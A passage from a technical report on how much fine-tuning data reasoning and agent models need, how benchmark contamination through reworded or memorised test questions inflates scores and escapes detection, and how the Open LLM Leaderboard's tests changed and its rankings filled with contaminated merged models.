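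Because 817 examples were enough for one model and far too few for another of the same size, the number is a poor guide to how many a third model would need. The experiment doesn't show whether 8,000 or 80,000 examples would have been enough for the older model. It also doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining, because Alibaba had tuned both models as assistants and may have improved that stage too, and there is evidence that Qwen2.5 had already seen some of the test problems. Part of the apparent saving from using less data is a cost shifted from the people who fine-tune a model to the company that pretrained it.

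### OpenThoughts: a thousand experiments

The OpenThoughts project set out to build the best public dataset for reasoning, whatever its size. By June 2025, Guha and colleagues had run more than a thousand controlled experiments. In most of them, they built a set of 31,600 examples, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on it and averaged the scores on eight tests of mathematics, programming and science. They varied one step of building the dataset at a time and kept the best option before moving to the next. The table shows some of those choices, with standard errors between 0.3 and 0.6 points.

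| Choice | Option | Average | Alternative | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sources of programming questions | Best two | 41.3 | Best sixteen | 36.4 |
| Answers per science question | Sixteen | 36.2 | One | 35.0 |
| Filtering of mathematics answers | Random half | 41.6 | Answers a GPT model verified | 40.0 |
| Teacher for mathematics | QwQ-32B | 44.2 | DeepSeek-R1 | 41.6 |

The first row supports quality over variety, since adding weaker sources lowered the score. Keeping the questions that a language model rated hardest, or gave the longest answers to, also beat random selection by 4 to 6 points in mathematics and programming. This is firmer evidence for selection than s1's result, which rests on four AIME problems.

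Filtering answers did not help. To make the comparison fair, the group generated 63,200 answers for each filtering method and trained on 31,600 of those that passed. In mathematics, a random half beat every filter, and no filter in any subject was clearly better than keeping everything. An earlier experiment with OpenThoughts-114k had more mixed results. Checking answers lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's average score from 45.0 to 41.9 but raised a 32-billion-parameter model's from 62.1 to 64.5. Requiring correct answers may therefore have been worthwhile for LIMO, given the size of its model.

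Asking the teacher model for several answers to each question is mainly useful for enlarging a dataset when good questions run out. With the total fixed at 31,600 examples, sixteen answers each to fewer questions did about as well as one answer each to many. The final dataset's 1.2 million examples, at sixteen answers per question, come from about 75,000 questions.

The oddest result is that students learned more from the solutions of QwQ-32B, a smaller reasoning model from Alibaba, than from R1's. R1 outscores QwQ-32B on several of the target tests, by 23 points on one of them, so a developer can't pick a teacher just by looking up its test scores.

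Guha and colleagues applied the winning choices on a large scale to build OpenThoughts3, which has 850,000 examples in mathematics, 250,000 in programming and 100,000 in science. Training on it raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 8.0 to 53.3 percent on AIME 2025, where DeepSeek's distilled model of the same size scored 38.0. Guha and colleagues had not used that test in their earlier decisions, and the competition took place after the release of Qwen2.5, so the starting model can't have memorised the problems.

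The dataset's size and recipe both raised the score. With 100,000 examples from OpenThoughts3, the same starting model reached 41.0 percent, so another 1.1 million examples added about 12 points. The model trained on the project's previous dataset, which had a million examples, scored only 38.7 percent, so a better recipe added more than 14 points at almost the same size.

### Why a thousand examples looked sufficient

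Guha and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on LIMO and on s1.1, a version of s1K with R1's solutions in place of Gemini's. Samples from OpenThoughts3 gave better results than either, and accuracy on most tests kept rising as the samples grew. This is an independent test of LIMO on a smaller model, but the test of s1 is less independent because Muennighoff helped write both the s1 and OpenThoughts papers.

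Models may have been trained too little on the small datasets in this comparison. For datasets of about a thousand examples, the group used seven passes and batches of 96, which comes to 73 updates. They had searched for suitable settings at each dataset size, but Kopiczko and colleagues later found that accuracy on long solutions kept improving with far more than seven passes.

Putting the projects side by side shows how much else differed. All scores are for AIME 2024.

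| Starting model | Training set | Examples | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-32B-Chat | LIMO | 817 | – | 10.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | LIMO | 817 | 16.5 | 57.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | s1K | 1,000 | 26.7 | 50.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | OpenThoughts3 sample | 100,000 | 4.7 | 37.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | OpenThoughts3 sample | 100,000 | 15.0 | 54.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | OpenThoughts3 | 1,200,000 | 15.0 | 69.0 |

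Model size probably explains much of the difference in how many examples are needed. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 needed 100,000 examples to approach the performance that a larger Qwen2.5 model reached with 817. Ye and colleagues measured nearly the same score for both models before training, so a model's starting score poorly predicts how much data it will need. A larger model may contain much more mathematical knowledge than its short answers show.

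A large model can still benefit from more data. DeepSeek's distilled 32-billion-parameter model, trained on 800,000 examples, scored 72.6 percent on AIME 2024, well above both LIMO and s1. On the easier MATH-500, it scored 94.3 percent, while LIMO, trained on 817 examples, scored 94.8 percent. Whether 817 examples appear to be enough therefore depends on the benchmark.

LIMO was also compared with an early version of OpenThoughts. A 7-billion-parameter model scored 25.3 percent on AIME 2025 when trained on that version's 114,000 examples, and 41.0 percent when trained on 100,000 examples from OpenThoughts3. Even if the comparison was fair, beating the older set is weak evidence that LIMO would beat the newer one.

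The teacher can matter as much as the number of examples. Guha and colleagues compared models trained on the s1K questions with solutions from three different teachers and got the following scores.

| Teacher | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 56.7 | 93.0 | 59.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 56.7 | 95.4 | 63.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40.0 | 87.0 | 51.5 |

On AIME 2025, training on R1's solutions gave 60.0 percent and training on Gemini's gave 26.7. Sky-T1 and Bespoke-Stratos, two sets of 17,000 examples, show a similar gap. They draw on the same question sources, but an early version of QwQ wrote the solutions for Sky-T1 and R1 wrote those for Bespoke-Stratos. Muennighoff and colleagues list the resulting 32-billion-parameter models at 43.3 and 63.3 percent on AIME 2024. The developers of Bespoke-Stratos also used a different method to remove wrong answers, so the change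 of teacher may not explain the whole difference.

The starting model's knowledge is the hardest difference to measure, and Llama's results are the best clue. Fine-tuning on 100,000 examples raised Llama's AIME 2025 score from 0.3 to 30.3 percent, so extra data can evidently make up for some of what a weaker starting model lacks. It didn't make up for all of it, since Qwen2.5 reached 41.0 percent with the same examples.

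### From solving problems to acting as an agent

An agent works on a task in many steps, typing commands or editing files and reading what comes back. Each training example consists of a task and the complete record of a teacher model working through it. *Data Recipes for Agentic Models* (Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) extended the OpenThoughts method to this kind of data. Two of its main tests are a 100-task subset of SWE-bench Verified, in which the agent must repair real software, and Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks.

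The table shows how Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, improved with their data. The last column gives its score after training on equal amounts of another public set, Nemotron-Terminal-Corpus, at the two dataset sizes for which they report it.

| Training examples | SWE-bench subset | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | SWE-bench subset, Nemotron data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.3 | 1.5 | – |
| 10,000 | 24.3 | 7.9 | 9.3 |
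| 31,600 | 26.3 | 7.9 | – |
| 100,000 | 39.7 | 10.9 | 34.3 |

The OpenThoughts data led by 15 points at 10,000 examples and by 5.4 points at 100,000, so the better recipe helped most when data were scarce. Quantity still mattered, since 100,000 examples of the weaker set beat 31,600 of the stronger one.

Nearly all of the gain beyond 10,000 examples came in the last step, and the kind of examples added seems to have mattered. With a 32-billion-parameter model, the group first tried recording more attempts at the same tasks, but scores barely changed between 31,600 and 100,000 examples. One of their four sources had only 997 distinct tasks, so they had a language model rewrite these into more than 21,000 versions with new wordings and requirements but the same underlying problems. Scores then rose by 7.7 points on the SWE-bench subset and 5.0 on Terminal-Bench over the same range.

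Selecting data worked better than choosing it at random here as well. Training on the tasks with the longest GPT-5 responses gave an average score of 17.4 over three tests, compared with 14.1 for random tasks. Keeping only records with at least five turns gave 18.0, compared with 14.5 for a random sample with the same number of tokens, so extra training text can't explain the difference. The strongest model was again a poor teacher, as GPT-5.3-Codex had the best scores of the five candidates but students trained on its records did worst.

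These experiments all start from Qwen3 models, so they don't show whether a model pretrained on more software-related data would need only a few hundred examples, as Qwen2.5-32B did for mathematics.

A small set did match a large one when Raoof and colleagues added reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen3-8B on 10,000 examples, then applied reinforcement learning on about 5,000 programming tasks with automatic tests. The resulting model averaged 27.9 percent on seven agent benchmarks, while the model trained on 100,000 examples averaged 27.4. Without the 10,000 examples, reinforcement learning failed almost completely, and the model scored 1.0 percent on the SWE-bench subset. The combination reduced the need for recorded examples more than the need for computing, since reinforcement learning alone occupied 24 A100 processors for about 46 hours.

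## Trained on reworded test questions: what contamination checks miss

Most of the accuracy figures in the dispute over small datasets come from public tests, whose questions anyone can download. Developers therefore search their training data for copies before they report a score. In November 2023, researchers from LMSYS, the group behind the Chatbot Arena ranking, showed that these searches can miss reworded questions. In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) trained models on reworded test questions. The usual search for shared words found no contamination, and models with 13 billion parameters scored about as well as GPT-4.

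### GPT-4's scores from a 13-billion-parameter model

A language model paraphrased or translated each test question, and a program searched the new version for runs of words from the original. If the program found any, the language model reworded the question again. The researchers then trained Llama 2 on the reworded questions, using 16 epochs for MMLU. For HumanEval, the programming test, they used CodeLlama, a version of Llama 2 with extra training on code.

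| Test | Model | Before | Trained on paraphrases | Trained on translations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Llama 2 13B | 54.8 | 85.9 | 80.9 (Chinese) |
| GSM8K | Llama 2 13B | 28.7 | 95.3 | – |
| HumanEval | CodeLlama 13B | 36.0 | 81.1 | 48.2 (C), 67.1 (five programming languages) |

GPT-4 scored 67.0 on HumanEval. Models trained on the original questions scored 100 percent on all three tests, and those trained on paraphrased questions scored only 5 to 19 points lower. In its blog post *Catch me if you can!*, LMSYS first announced the result as a breakthrough, reporting that OpenAI's decontamination method had found no contamination, and then explained that the training data contained reworded test questions.

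On MMLU and GSM8K, the original models had five worked examples in their prompts and the trained ones had none, so the comparison doesn't favor the trained models. But the experiment is an extreme case, because the models trained only on reworded test questions. It shows that such questions can greatly raise a score, but it doesn't measure how much they raise scores in practice.

### Searching for shared words

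An n-gram is a run of *n* words. GPT-3's developers treated a shared run of 13 words as contamination. GPT-4's developers used a run of 50 characters, and Yang and colleagues used a run of 10 words.

One GSM8K problem concerns Janet, whose ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes muffins with four and sells the rest at $2 each, so she earns (16 − 3 − 4) × 2 = 18 dollars. In the paraphrase, the ducks "produce" the eggs and Janet "consumes" three. The numbers, steps and answer are the same, but the two versions share at most four words in a row, as in "muffins for her friends". That phrase is 25 characters long, counting the spaces on either side, so neither the 10-word rule nor the 50-character rule produces a match.

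A much lighter edit would also get past a 10-word search. Changing every tenth word leaves at most nine unchanged words in a row, so a question can keep 90 percent of its wording and still pass. Searching for runs of four words would catch the paraphrase, but it would also flag any training text that contains "at the farmers' market". Even the 10-word search gives false alarms. Two different MMLU questions about group theory match because both list the options "True, True", "False, False", "True, False" and "False, True".

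### Searching for similar meanings

Comparing embeddings doesn't depend on exact wording, but it requires a similarity cut-off. Suppose an embedding model gives Janet's problem the vector (2, 1, 2), which has length 3. This vector and those below are invented to show the arithmetic.

| Training question | Vector | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase of Janet's problem | (3, 2, 6) | 20 / (3 × 7) ≈ 0.95 |
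| A different problem, about selling lemons | (1, 2, 2) | 8 / (3 × 3) ≈ 0.89 |
| Janet's problem in Chinese | (−2, 2, 1) | 0 / (3 × 3) = 0 |

A cut-off of 0.8 catches the paraphrase, but it also removes the harmless lemon problem and misses the translation. Raising the cut-off to 0.9 would keep the lemon problem but miss any paraphrase that scored 0.85.

No single similarity cut-off suits every subject. Yang and colleagues measured the similarity between different questions within the same MMLU subject. Abstract algebra questions are so similar that a cut-off of 0.4 would flag many that aren't rewordings. A cut-off of 0.8 works for algebra but makes reworded sociology questions hard to find.

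They then tested each method on 100 reworded pairs and 100 random pairs per subject. The F1 score combines the leaks found ($TP$), the false alarms ($FP$) and the leaks missed ($FN$):

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}.$$

A perfect method scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5. The embedding methods used a cut-off of 0.5.

| Method | Paraphrased algebra | Paraphrased sociology | Paraphrased US history | Translated algebra | Translated sociology | Translated US history |
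|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10-word runs | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| English embeddings | 0.985 | 0.985 | 0.805 | 0.179 | 0.020 | 0 |
| Multilingual embeddings | 0.934 | 0.985 | 0.111 | 0.939 | 1 | 0.985 |
| Retrieval and a model | 0.960 | 0.940 | 0.970 | 0.990 | 0.950 | 0.980 |

A method that finds one leak in 100 and raises no false alarms scores 0.020. Multilingual embeddings handled translations but did badly on paraphrased history questions. The first row contains zeros because the researchers had kept rewording the questions until a search for shared words failed. A developer who rewords a question by accident may leave longer runs of words intact.

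### Retrieving candidates and asking a model

The last row of the table is the group's own method. For each test question, it retrieves the *k* most similar training examples, then uses a strong model such as GPT-4 to check whether each one rewords the question. It needs no similarity cut-off, because the model checks the nearest examples however low their similarity. Retrieval also keeps the number of model calls manageable. Comparing each of MMLU's 14,042 questions with all 25,000 training examples would take 351 million calls, while checking only the closest example to each question takes 14,042.

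Yang and colleagues applied the method to public datasets. The last column gives the share of test questions that they found reworded in the training set.

| Fine-tuning set | Examples | Test | Questions matched | Share of test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeAlpaca | 20,000 | HumanEval | 21 | 12.8% |
| CodeExercise-Python | 27,000 | HumanEval | 26 | 15.9% |
| Evol-Instruct-Code | 78,300 | HumanEval | 13 | 7.9% |
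| MathInstruct | 262,000 | MATH | 769 | 15.4% |
| MATH's own training set | 7,500 | MATH | 79 | 1.6% |
| FLAN, one subset | 184,000 | MMLU | 76 | 0.5% |
| WizardLM-Evol-Instruct | 143,000 | MMLU | 75 | 0.5% |

An OpenAI model generated the CodeAlpaca dataset, and one of the examples that match test questions asks for a program that adds the numbers from 1 to *n*. The model may have reproduced a test question from its training data, or it may have produced an obvious exercise independently. *The Illusion of Reasoning* (2026) describes the same kind of accidental contamination, in which a teacher model writes examples that closely mirror a benchmark. Small datasets are particularly at risk because teacher models often write the answers and sometimes the questions.

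The line between a reworded question and a new one is also unclear. A GSM8K test problem about the ages of Emil, his father and his brother closely resembles one in the training data about Diane, Alex and Allison, with different numbers. Yang and colleagues leave open whether such pairs count as contamination. They also did not retrain any model without the matched examples, so the table measures exposure to test questions but not how much, if at all, that exposure raised scores.

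### A filter with an 80 percent cut-off

The Platypus filter, an 80 percent cut-off followed by manual review, would probably catch a close English paraphrase that a search for shared words would miss, such as the one about Janet's ducks. Manual review also helps with false alarms, since a person can see that the lemon problem is different.

In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched Olmo 3's training data for semantic duplicates, which they define as examples that teach a model enough to solve a test item, even if the wording is entirely different. Among sampled pairs with a similarity above 0.8, between 60 and 85 percent were real duplicates, so flagging every pair above that threshold would leave plenty of false alarms to review.

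Manual review can't recover a leak that scored below the cut-off, because the reviewer never sees it. Nvidia's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports how many leaks a similar rule finds. The developers altered questions from two tests in 13 ways, including paraphrase, translation and cropping. A similarity cut-off of 0.85 found 61.2 percent of the altered questions from Terminal-Bench and 47.4 percent of those from GPQA Diamond. These figures don't transfer directly to Platypus, which used a lower cut-off and a different embedding model, and some of the alterations were severe. But they make it unlikely that an 80 percent rule finds nearly every leak.

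The filter also misses questions from tests it doesn't check, such as MATH.

### Fifty leaked questions

Suppose 50 test questions leak into a training set. The table compares one epoch over a million examples with 15 epochs over 1,000, using batches of 32.

| | 1,000,000 examples | 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked share of the training set | 0.005% | 5% |
| Times the model trains on each leaked question | 1 | 15 |
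| Total updates | 31,250 | about 469 |
| Updates per leaked example, on average | 625 | 0.6 |

A typical batch from the small set contains one or two leaked questions, while a model trained on the large set goes through hundreds of updates on other material between one leaked question and the next.

The size of the test also affects how much the score rises. If the 50 questions come from HumanEval's 164, a model that scored 36 percent would have solved about 18 of them anyway. Solving all 50 would add 32 correct answers, or 19.5 percentage points. Fifty questions from MMLU, a much larger test, could add at most 0.36 points.

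The comparison is somewhat unfair to small datasets, because it holds the number of leaks fixed. A million examples from the same sources would probably contain far more than 50 leaked questions. Someone could also read all of a thousand examples, but this only helps if they can recognise the test questions. Ye and colleagues, for example, drew LIMO's candidate problems partly from past AIME papers and from MATH, whose training set contains rewordings of 79 of its own test problems.

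Spiesberger and colleagues tested the effect of a 5 percent leak. They split the questions from MuSR, a test of multi-step reasoning about stories, into two halves of 125. They fine-tuned three base models on 10,000 ordinary examples for 10 epochs, then repeated the training with 500 of those examples replaced by four rewritten versions of each question in the first half. The table shows how many percentage points the leak added compared with clean training.

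| Model | Questions that leaked | Questions that did not leak |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | +16.9 | +11.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | +13.2 | +9.9 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | +15.3 | +11.4 |

The last column is more troubling because scores rose even on questions whose rewordings weren't in the training data. Discarding the leaked questions from a test would therefore not remove the whole effect. Spiesberger and colleagues call this shallow generalization because, in a related experiment, training on MuSR duplicates raised scores on the rest of MuSR by about 20 points but didn't raise them on a similar test. However, the similar test was so hard that Olmo 3 scored near chance on it, which could have hidden a real improvement. Part of Olmo's gain in the table came from a decline in the clean model, whose score on the second half fell from 57.4 to 51.0 percent between epochs 5 and 10.

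The effect varies by test. On ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, training on reworded duplicates barely raised accuracy, and one kind of duplicate lowered it by more than 8 points.

Singh (2026), in *LeakScale*, isolated the effect of a leak more strictly. Each of 2,048 programming tasks had four possible answers, and the right one depended only on a private fact that couldn't be worked out from the task. Singh trained one adapter on the facts for half the tasks and a second on the rest, so each task had both an exposed and an unexposed model. Exposure raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points from the 25 percent expected by guessing. Most of the gain remained when Singh reworded the tasks, so a reworded test can't be relied on to expose a leak. The size of the gain is a poor guide to ordinary fine-tuning, because the adapters trained on each fact 64 times and Singh then ran them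 at reduced strength.

### Test problems that Qwen2.5 already knew

A fine-tuned model also inherits whatever its base model has memorised. LIMO and s1 both started from Qwen2.5, and both reported scores above 90 percent on MATH-500. In July 2025, Wu, Zhang and colleagues gave models the first 60 percent of each test problem and checked whether they reproduced the rest exactly (*Reasoning or Memorization?*). The table gives the percentage of problems they completed.

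| Test | Problems | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 54.6 | 21.2 | 3.8 |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 0 |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

One MATH-500 problem is to find how many integers *n* greater than 1 make 2²⁴ a perfect *n*th power. Given only the opening words, up to "is", Qwen2.5-7B completed the question word for word and gave the correct answer, 7. Llama made up a different question. Given 60 percent of each problem's text, Qwen2.5-Math-7B correctly answered 53.6 percent of MATH-500 problems but only 2.0 percent of LiveMathBench problems, which are newer than the model.

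Yang and colleagues had warned in 2023 that completing a test question doesn't prove a model trained on it. That objection is weak here, because a model that was generally good at guessing how problems end should also have been able to complete the 2025 problems. They also warned that a model trained on reworded questions won't complete the originals, so a completion rate of zero doesn't rule out contamination.

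The finding was part of an argument about reinforcement learning. Other researchers had found that Qwen2.5 improved on MATH-500 even when the training rewards were random, and suggested that training brought out useful habits, such as reasoning in code. Wu and colleagues argued that training brought out memorised answers instead. They tested this with newly generated arithmetic problems of 5 and 10 steps, on which the model improved steadily with correct rewards but not with random ones. This is good evidence that random rewards don't teach arithmetic, but it doesn't rule out the first explanation, because habits that help in competition mathematics may not help with long calculations involving awkward decimals.

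Later work supports part of each explanation. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) reports the same completion pattern in Qwen3-8B but not in Llama or OLMo, yet it attributes a small gain on LiveMathBench to better reasoning rather than memorised answers. According to *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), it is still unclear why further training helps one version of a model use a skill more readily than another.

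High MATH-500 scores are therefore weak evidence that fine-tuning on a small dataset gave a Qwen2.5 model new ability. Wu and colleagues did not test the 32-billion-parameter model that LIMO and s1 used, but it belongs to the same series as the models they tested. Memorisation can't explain every high score, since a model trained on the s1K questions with R1's solutions scored 60 percent on AIME 2025.

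Comparing two models with the same base may not fully cancel out inherited contamination either. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* describes models that were pretrained on varying numbers of copies of the MATH test set, then fine-tuned on MATH's training problems. Fine-tuning lowered the test loss when pretraining had included fewer than 10 copies, but raised it when there had been more than 10. The same training data can therefore look helpful or harmful depending on what the base model had already memorised.

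### Writing a new test

Testing a model on newly written problems is a more direct way to find out whether it can solve unfamiliar ones. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this for GSM8K in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. People at Scale AI wrote GSM1k, a set of 1,205 school mathematics problems, without help from language models, and the company kept it private.

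The comparison works only if the new problems are as hard as the old ones. Zhang and colleagues matched the number of steps and the size of the answers, and discarded problems when a second person got a different answer. People shown four GSM8K problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8 percent of the time, close to the 20 percent expected by chance. People solved an average of 4.07 old problems or 4.36 new ones in 15 minutes, so the new test was, if anything, slightly easier.

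The models with the largest drops scored 8 percent lower on the new problems. The Phi and Mistral families did worse at almost every size, as did many little-known models near the top of the Open LLM Leaderboard. The strongest models of the time, including those from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, showed almost no drop. Phi-2 scored 6 percent lower but still solved more than half of the new problems, so a drop didn't mean that a model could only recite answers.

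Leaked questions probably explain only part of the drop in scores from GSM8K to GSM1k. Models that assigned the GSM8K test text a higher probability tended to have larger drops, but the correlation was only 0.36, and one of the models with the largest drops assigned the text a fairly low probability. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers may also have collected training data resembling the test, or chosen which version of a model to release by its GSM8K score. A new test like GSM1k detects the effects of all three, whereas a search for leaked questions can detect only leaks. But a new test measures the gap without identifying its cause, and it loses its value once its questions become public.

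### Contamination searches in 2026

Spiesberger and colleagues found that published filters missed most semantic duplicates of test problems in Olmo 3's training data. They searched all of the model's post-training data and 1 percent of its pretraining data. Every problem in MBPP, a test of basic Python programming, had at least one semantic duplicate, as did 76 percent of problems from the programming site CodeForces. When they applied the filters to these duplicates, the best one removed 6.5 percent of those from CodeForces, and all of the filters together removed 10.9 percent. Together, the filters removed 0.6 percent of the MBPP duplicates.

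Those high rates partly reflect a broad definition. One MBPP problem is to write a function that flattens a nested list, a standard exercise that any large collection of code will contain. Many people would call learning from such examples ordinary study. But the search also found exact copies of at least 49.5 percent of the ZebraLogic test in Olmo's reinforcement learning data, an error Olmo's developers have since fixed.

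Nvidia's developers now use the older methods, shared words and similarity, to shortlist candidates, and Claude Opus 4.6 then judges whether each would give an unfair advantage. In their test, the judge found 87.5 percent of altered questions from Terminal-Bench and 79.1 percent of those from GPQA Diamond, with one false alarm among 12,763 uncontaminated questions. The whole procedure found more than 93 percent of paraphrases on both benchmarks, and 94.7 percent of translations on Terminal-Bench and 79.4 percent on GPQA Diamond. *TRACER* (2026), a similar method for programming data, reached an F1 score of 0.91 on 540 human-labelled pairs.

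In Nvidia's own post-training data, the procedure removed 20,671 examples. These made up about 0.09 percent of the data, yet they matched a quarter of the problems in MATH-500, including some translated into Chinese. The share of training data removed is therefore a poor measure of how much of a test leaked. Nvidia's method still depends on a cut-off, because it passes the judge only pairs with a similarity of at least 0.75 or at least half of their word runs in common.

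Other developers still check only for shared words. For the models described in *K2-Horizon* (2026), the developers searched the training data for runs of eight words that also appear in test questions. The highest match rate in any part of the data was 0.026 percent, but they acknowledge that the search can't find paraphrased or translated questions. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends treating "no contamination detected" as a result that depends on the method and on access to the data, not as proof that the data are clean.

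People without access to the training data must infer leaks from a model's behaviour, which is less reliable. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) describes tests of such detectors on 25 open models, 21 of them instruction-tuned. It attributes the detectors' failures mainly to the scale of the models and data, and to differences between the text used to calibrate a detector and the benchmark being checked.

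## The Open LLM Leaderboard: what happened when fine-tuning became cheap

Platypus came first on Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, which anyone could enter and which ran every submitted model through the same public tests. The leaderboard scored more than 11,000 models between 2023 and its retirement in March 2025, according to *OpenEvals*, the leaderboard team's page. Many entries were fine-tuned or merged versions of a few base models. By early 2024, one person with one processor could make a new entry in minutes, and a high rank had become much weaker evidence that a model was good.

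### Four tests, then seven, then six new ones

Hugging Face started the Open LLM Leaderboard because its researchers could not reproduce other developers' results. According to Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again*, developers published scores without reproducible code and often used prompts chosen to give their model its best chance. The leaderboard gave every model the same questions in the same order and used the same software to run the tests. Its first four tests, ARC-Challenge, HellaSwag, MMLU and TruthfulQA, were all multiple-choice.

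Using the same questions did not make the scores comparable with anyone else's. In 2023 users noticed that LLaMA 65B's MMLU score was far below the one its developers had published. The company ran three scoring programs on the same models and reported the results in Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?*:

| Model | MMLU's original program | HELM | Leaderboard's program |
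|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 63.6 | 63.7 | 48.8 |
| LLaMA 30B | 58.4 | 58.3 | 45.7 |
| Falcon 40B | 55.8 | 57.1 | 52.7 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 26.2 | 25.6 | 33.3 |

The original program compares the probabilities a model gives to the letters A, B, C and D and takes the most probable letter as its answer. HELM, a Stanford test suite, takes the most probable next token from the model's whole vocabulary and counts the answer as correct only if that token is the right letter. The leaderboard's program compared the probabilities of whole answers, each letter together with its text. Falcon 40B ranked first of these four models by the leaderboard's method and third by the other two. Hugging Face then rescored all the models with an updated program that matched the original.

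In the autumn of 2023 the company added GSM8K and two other tests: DROP, which asks for counting and arithmetic on Wikipedia paragraphs, and WinoGrande, which asks which of two words fits a gap in a sentence. clefourrier (2023), in *NEW! OpenLLMLeaderboard 2023 fall update*, explained that the first four tests measured mostly knowledge and some reasoning, and that the team wanted to rank models more fairly and give users more information. After the staff re-ran more than 2,000 models, the order of the pretrained models hardly changed, but many fine-tuned models of 13 billion parameters or more changed places. One would expect this if fine-tuning had raised scores on the four old tests more than it had raised general ability, though faults in the new tests may also have moved some models.

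DROP stayed on the leaderboard for only weeks. Nearly all models scored below 10 out of 100 on it. Hugging Face's post about the problem, *Open LLM Leaderboard*, traces the low scores mainly to a rule that ended a model's answer at the first full stop, so 12.25 was cut to 12. Better models gave the right answer but then started a new line and invented the next passage, so the program compared a long text with a one-word reference answer. A separate fault made the program miss a correct number if a line break followed it. Hugging Face removed the test rather than re-run more than half of the examples to correct the scores.

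Hugging Face replaced the whole set of tests in June 2024 and gave three reasons. Models had reached the human baseline on HellaSwag, MMLU and ARC, so these tests no longer distinguished between them. Some newer models showed signs of contamination, particularly on GSM8K and TruthfulQA, whose questions had appeared in instruction tuning sets. Some tests also had errors, including wrong answers in MMLU and the rule that cut off GSM8K responses at a colon. The six new tests were MMLU-Pro (a revised MMLU with ten options per question), GPQA, MuSR, IFEval, BBH and the hardest problems in MATH.

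The company also changed how it averaged the tests. If random guessing scores $r$ percent on a test, a raw score $s$ becomes

$$s' = 100 \times \frac{s - r}{100 - r},$$

and anything below chance counts as 0. In Hugging Face's example, model A scores 0 on a test with written answers and 52 on a test with two options per question, while model B scores 10 and 40. The raw averages are 26 and 25, so A seems slightly better. But 52 is hardly better than tossing a coin. After the conversion A has 0 and 4, B has 10 and 0, and B leads by 5 to 2.

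The first results under the new system raised doubts about fine-tuning. Llama-3-70B-Instruct, second in the new ranking, scored 4.92 on GPQA, while its base model scored 19.67. Converted back to raw accuracy, assuming four options per question, those scores are about 29 and 40 percent. Hugging Face wondered whether Meta's extensive instruction tuning had damaged the model's expert knowledge. Some chat models also did much worse on MATH than their base models, which Hugging Face attributed to wordy answers.

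Part of the MATH gap may have come from another scoring fault. *Benchmark Leaderboards Need Footnotes, Not Just Rankings* recounts that Hugging Face re-scored 3,751 submissions in February 2025 because its program had rejected correct answers in an unexpected format. The correction raised the average MATH score by 4.66 points and moved some models more than 200 places in the overall ranking.

A month later the leaderboard closed. In a post of 14 March, burtenshaw called it "completed, retired, dead" and recommended several specialised rankings instead, including Chatbot Arena for chat and GAIA for agents. The post contains no reason for the closure, but in it burtenshaw welcomed the community not relying on one company to evaluate every model. One amateur developer replied that people who trained their own models now had nowhere to compare them with the official figures.

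### Contaminated models and their descendants

A merge takes its weights from other models, so it can inherit test questions they have memorised, and the person who makes it may never see the training data. In *Potential data contamination with regards to ultrafeedback-binarized and Nectar datasets*, a discussion on the leaderboard's forum, users traced this problem through one family of models. Nectar and UltraFeedback, two collections of rated responses, contained prompts from TruthfulQA. LeoScorpius-7B-Chat-DPO was trained on Nectar. A merge called trinity-v1 included LeoScorpius, go-bruins-v2.1.1 was built on trinity-v1, and GreenNodeLM-v3olet-7B included go-bruins.

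One user traced ten of the top 20 models to the two datasets. Two were false alarms. Upstage had trained SOLAR on a version of UltraFeedback without the TruthfulQA prompts, and the other model was another developer's fine-tune of SOLAR. SaylorTwift, who led Hugging Face's work on contamination, tested the suspected models and reported that they were contaminated on at least TruthfulQA. Hugging Face flagged them and began hiding flagged models by default.

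The ranking helped contamination spread, because people chose the highest-scoring models to merge into new ones, and those models were disproportionately contaminated. One participant described merges of merges with eight or more ancestors, some of them fine-tuned on contaminated data between merges. Others objected that go-bruins was the best small model they had used for fantasy games or for humour. They may well have been right, because a model can still be good when leaked test data has made its score useless.

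Daniel Hromada, using hardware at the Berlin University of the Arts, deliberately contaminated a model called *UDKai_Garrulus*. According to its page, he trained it for two epochs on a slightly modified WinoGrande dataset, using direct preference optimization, which trains a model to favour one given response over another. The training took a few minutes on a single processor, and Garrulus became the first model with 7 billion parameters to average more than 75 percent on the leaderboard.

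Hromada then released Turdus, which was trained in the same way but for only one epoch, and asked people to look at the other five tests before flagging the model. The scores come from Hromada (2024), in *udkai_Turdus*, and the changes are this report's own calculations.

| Test | Starting model | Turdus | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 71.42 | 73.38 | +1.96 |
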